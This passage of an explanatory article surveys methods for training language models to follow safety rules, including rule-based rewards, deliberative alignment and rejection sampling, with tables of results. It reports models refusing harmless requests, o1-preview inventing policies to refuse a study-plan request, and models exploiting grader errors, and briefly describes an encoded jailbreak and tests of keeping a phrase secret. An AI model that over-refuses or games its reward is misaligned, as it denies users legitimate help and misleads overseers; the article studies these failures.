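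Both kinds of student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. Ye and colleagues write that the on-policy version consistently did best, but it did slightly worse in one of the six comparisons. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so several of the other differences could also be due to chance.

On-policy learning seems to matter more for refusals. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026) tried to transfer the caution of a small model that had learned safety during pretraining to an ordinary model of the same size. On-policy distillation came closest to matching the teacher's resistance to attacks. The student trained off-policy could be easier to attack than a model with only ordinary safety training.

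Two methods from June 2026 put a written code of conduct in the teacher's prompt. *PolicyAlign* (2026) minimises KL(student‖teacher), on the grounds that a safe model must avoid forbidden answers but doesn't need to produce every acceptable one. That is the choice of student B in the earlier table. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) first fine-tunes the teacher on a mixture of safe rewritten answers and the base model's normal answers, because the code of conduct can otherwise make the teacher curt or overcautious, and the student would copy that.

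In *EOPSA* (2026), the student became safer than the initial teacher after about 200 training steps. The proposed explanation is that the method trains only on the words that matter for recognising a risk and refusing, so the student doesn't copy the teacher's hesitations.

### When a rule is a sentence

Unlike the formula for the shark rule, the rule "Refusals should not be judgmental" does not give every output a definite truth value, so a person or a program has to read each answer and decide whether it complies. In large-scale training, the judge is usually another language model, called the grader, and its mistakes become part of the reward.

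In the earlier example, 5% of answers break the rule. Suppose now that the grader misses a tenth of these violations and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. With a penalty of 3, the optimal model then breaks the rule 0.77% of the time instead of 0.26%. Even an infinite penalty only lowers this to 0.53%, because it has no effect on the violations the grader misses. The result could be worse in practice, since language models can learn to exploit the errors of a learned reward, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

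Precise instructions make grading easier. *SpecAlign* (2026), for example, tells its grader to count an evasive answer as a refusal, but not a full answer with a short safety note.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's rules down much further. They found that a language model is more accurate when it answers one narrow question, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than when it applies a whole policy at once. Their grader therefore estimates the probability that each of a list of simple statements is true of an answer. The total reward is

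R = helpfulness score + Σ w_i × φ_i

where φ_i is mostly the grader's probability for statement i and w_i is its weight. A few further φ's measure how likely the answer is to be, for example, "ideal" or "unacceptable" overall.

Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse, and the weights (invented for this example) are 1.5 for "refuses", −1 for "judgmental" and −1.5 for "complies".

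| Answer | Helpfulness | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.64 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Harmful answer | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

The helpfulness score alone would put the harmful answer first. Mu and colleagues fit the weights so that each answer scores at least 1 point higher than every worse one. Here the polite refusal scores only 0.93 higher than the judgmental one, so fitting would make the weight for "judgmental" slightly more negative. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights. The researchers also needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

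### What the grader's accuracy changed

They measured the grader's accuracy on those 518 answers with four sizes of model.

| Grader | Smallest | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 43.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 93.6 |

The smallest grader judged fewer than half of these yes-or-no statements correctly. Even the largest would judge six in a row correctly only about 67% of the time if its errors were independent. When Mu and colleagues trained the same chat model with different graders, safety stayed about the same, but larger graders led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

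The main comparison was between large models trained with a helpfulness reward alone, with added safety labels from people, or with the rule-based reward. Researchers who knew the policy then judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training (%) | No unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Safety labels from people | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
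| Rule-based reward | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so unsafe answers and needless refusals count equally. A developer who cares more about unsafe answers might prefer the model trained on people's labels. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, an automatic check found unsafe content in 0.2% of that model's answers, compared with 4.0% for the rule-based model and 30.7% for the helpfulness-only model.

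In an early run with human labels, the model showed a new form of vacuous satisfaction. It scored perfectly on safety by refusing every request in the test, including the harmless ones. The labellers had supplied too few examples of bad refusals for the model to learn from the reward that refusing could be wrong. In another case, some labellers preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US telephone hotline, which is of no use to people elsewhere. Correcting such problems usually requires new labels, whereas with rule-based rewards a developer can change a statement and refit the weights.

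### Training a model to reason about its rules

During the training of Mu and colleagues, only the grader reads the policy. The chat model learns from sample answers that fit the policy, and then from the rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI used it for o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Training has four stages:

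1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the policy in its prompt and let it reason and answer. A grader that sees the policy filters the results.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that sees the policy.

The second and third stages are a form of off-policy distillation that uses sampled texts instead of the teacher's probabilities. The student also copies the reasoning, in which the teacher recalls the policy and applies it to the case. In one example, a user encodes a request by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and asks for a reply that doesn't reveal the decoded text. The model decodes the request and finds a question about hiding payments from the police. It recalls that the policy forbids helping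 people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI's method needs no answers written or labelled by people, so it is easy to scale, but it relies heavily on trusting models. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Deliberative Alignment* that a model judges output from the same kind of model during training, so an early mistake can become fixed and grow. People check the finished model, but they can find only the faults they can recognise. On this view, the method suits a model that already has good goals but misapplies its rules, and does little for one with the wrong goals.

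A reader of that essay also asked how likely a harm must be before a rule against causing it forbids an action, and what a model should do when every option breaks some rule. When rules are expressed as formulas, a rule weight λ gives at least a crude answer to the second question. A written policy often leaves both questions to the model's judgement.

Later work has tried to make the approach more flexible. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) argues that memorising one policy works for fixed rules, but businesses each have their own rules and change them. Its method gives the model the current rules at the time of answering, generates several candidate answers and selects the best one within a limit on risk.

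### Why training alone can't guarantee a hard rule

All these methods reduce violations without eliminating them. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) explains why fine-tuning can't eliminate them. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so any text that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible afterwards, however unlikely.

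Blocking forbidden words during generation guarantees that the output follows the rule, but it can distort the rest of the output. Suppose a model writes two words, the first is equally likely to be "very" or "quite", and the rule forbids "bad".

| Text | Original model | Hard-rule teacher | Block "bad" when it comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| very bad | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| very good | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
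| quite bad | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| quite good | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The hard-rule teacher keeps the permitted texts in their original proportions, but blocking makes "very good" five times as common as it should be. To avoid this, the model would have to look ahead and choose "very" less often, because that word usually leads to a violation.

Kim and colleagues prove, under a widely held assumption, that for some models and easily checked rules, no language model that runs in reasonable time can match the hard-rule teacher exactly. For example, a model might write a difficult logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with the rule that the solution must be correct. Checking a solution is quick, but the teacher writes only puzzles that have one, so a model that matched it exactly would have to look ahead while writing the puzzle and work out whether a solution exists. Its probabilities could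 then be used to solve a class of problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no fast general method (the assumption P ≠ NP).

The theorem concerns matching the teacher exactly. A model could still obey the rule without such a match, for example by producing only one permitted sentence. The theorem also doesn't imply that every rule is hard, and for many simple rules a close approximation of the teacher may be enough.

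Their remedy, GUARD, combines training with rejection. They train a student to approximate the hard-rule teacher, then generate answers until one passes the check. If the acceptance rate is the share of the student's answers that pass,

KL(teacher‖student) = KL(teacher‖accepted answers) − ln(acceptance rate)

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so the closer the student is to the teacher, the tighter the limit on both the distortion and the wasted attempts.

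One test required the word "amazing" in a text of 30 words or word fragments. Training raised the share of texts that passed from about 0.23% to 41.6%. Simply asking for "amazing" in the prompt also produced many valid texts, but they were less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. Another test asked for a very positive ending to a story with a sad beginning, and training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

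Violations of most rules of conduct are rare to begin with, so rejection requires few extra attempts. In the example with 0.26% violations, it would add about one per 380 answers. But the guarantee covers only violations the checker can detect. If the checker misses a tenth of violations, as in the earlier example, rejecting every flagged answer from the original model leaves a violation rate of 0.53%, the same as with an infinite penalty.

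### Rule-following in a deployed model

*OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports detailed measurements for o1 and for GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without extended reasoning. The measurements date from December 2024, so they show what the method achieved when it was introduced.

| Test (% passed) | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: no unsafe content | 71.3 | 92.0 |
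| Harmless requests that sound harmful: answered | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Harmful requests with images: no unsafe content | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48 | 96 |
| Maths tutor told by the system message not to reveal answers | 33 | 95 |
| Developer's instruction followed over the user's | 68 | 78 |
| Forbidden phrase withheld from a user | 74 | 91 |
| Forbidden phrase withheld from a developer | 82 | 70 |

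The improvement was large but uneven. When developer and user instructions conflicted, o1 followed the wrong one more than a fifth of the time, and it revealed the forbidden phrase to developers more often than GPT-4o did. The table also can't show how much of the gain came from learning the policy, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in other ways, including its ability to reason at length. Good results against known attacks also don't establish how well the model would resist new ones. thezvi notes that the tests of o1 used attacks designed for models that didn't reason about their rules.

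A model that recalls its rules from memory can also follow rules that don't exist. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check about 102,000 answers from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 180 answers, and in 91 of them the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. When one user asked for help with a study plan for a university application, the model reasoned that this would be a kind of academic cheating and that it must not write the text, so it refused. These counts are uncertain because GPT-4o was right only 92% of the time on a small test set.

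Part of the remaining problem may come from what a model learned before its safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models, and uses that link to make answers safer at inference time.
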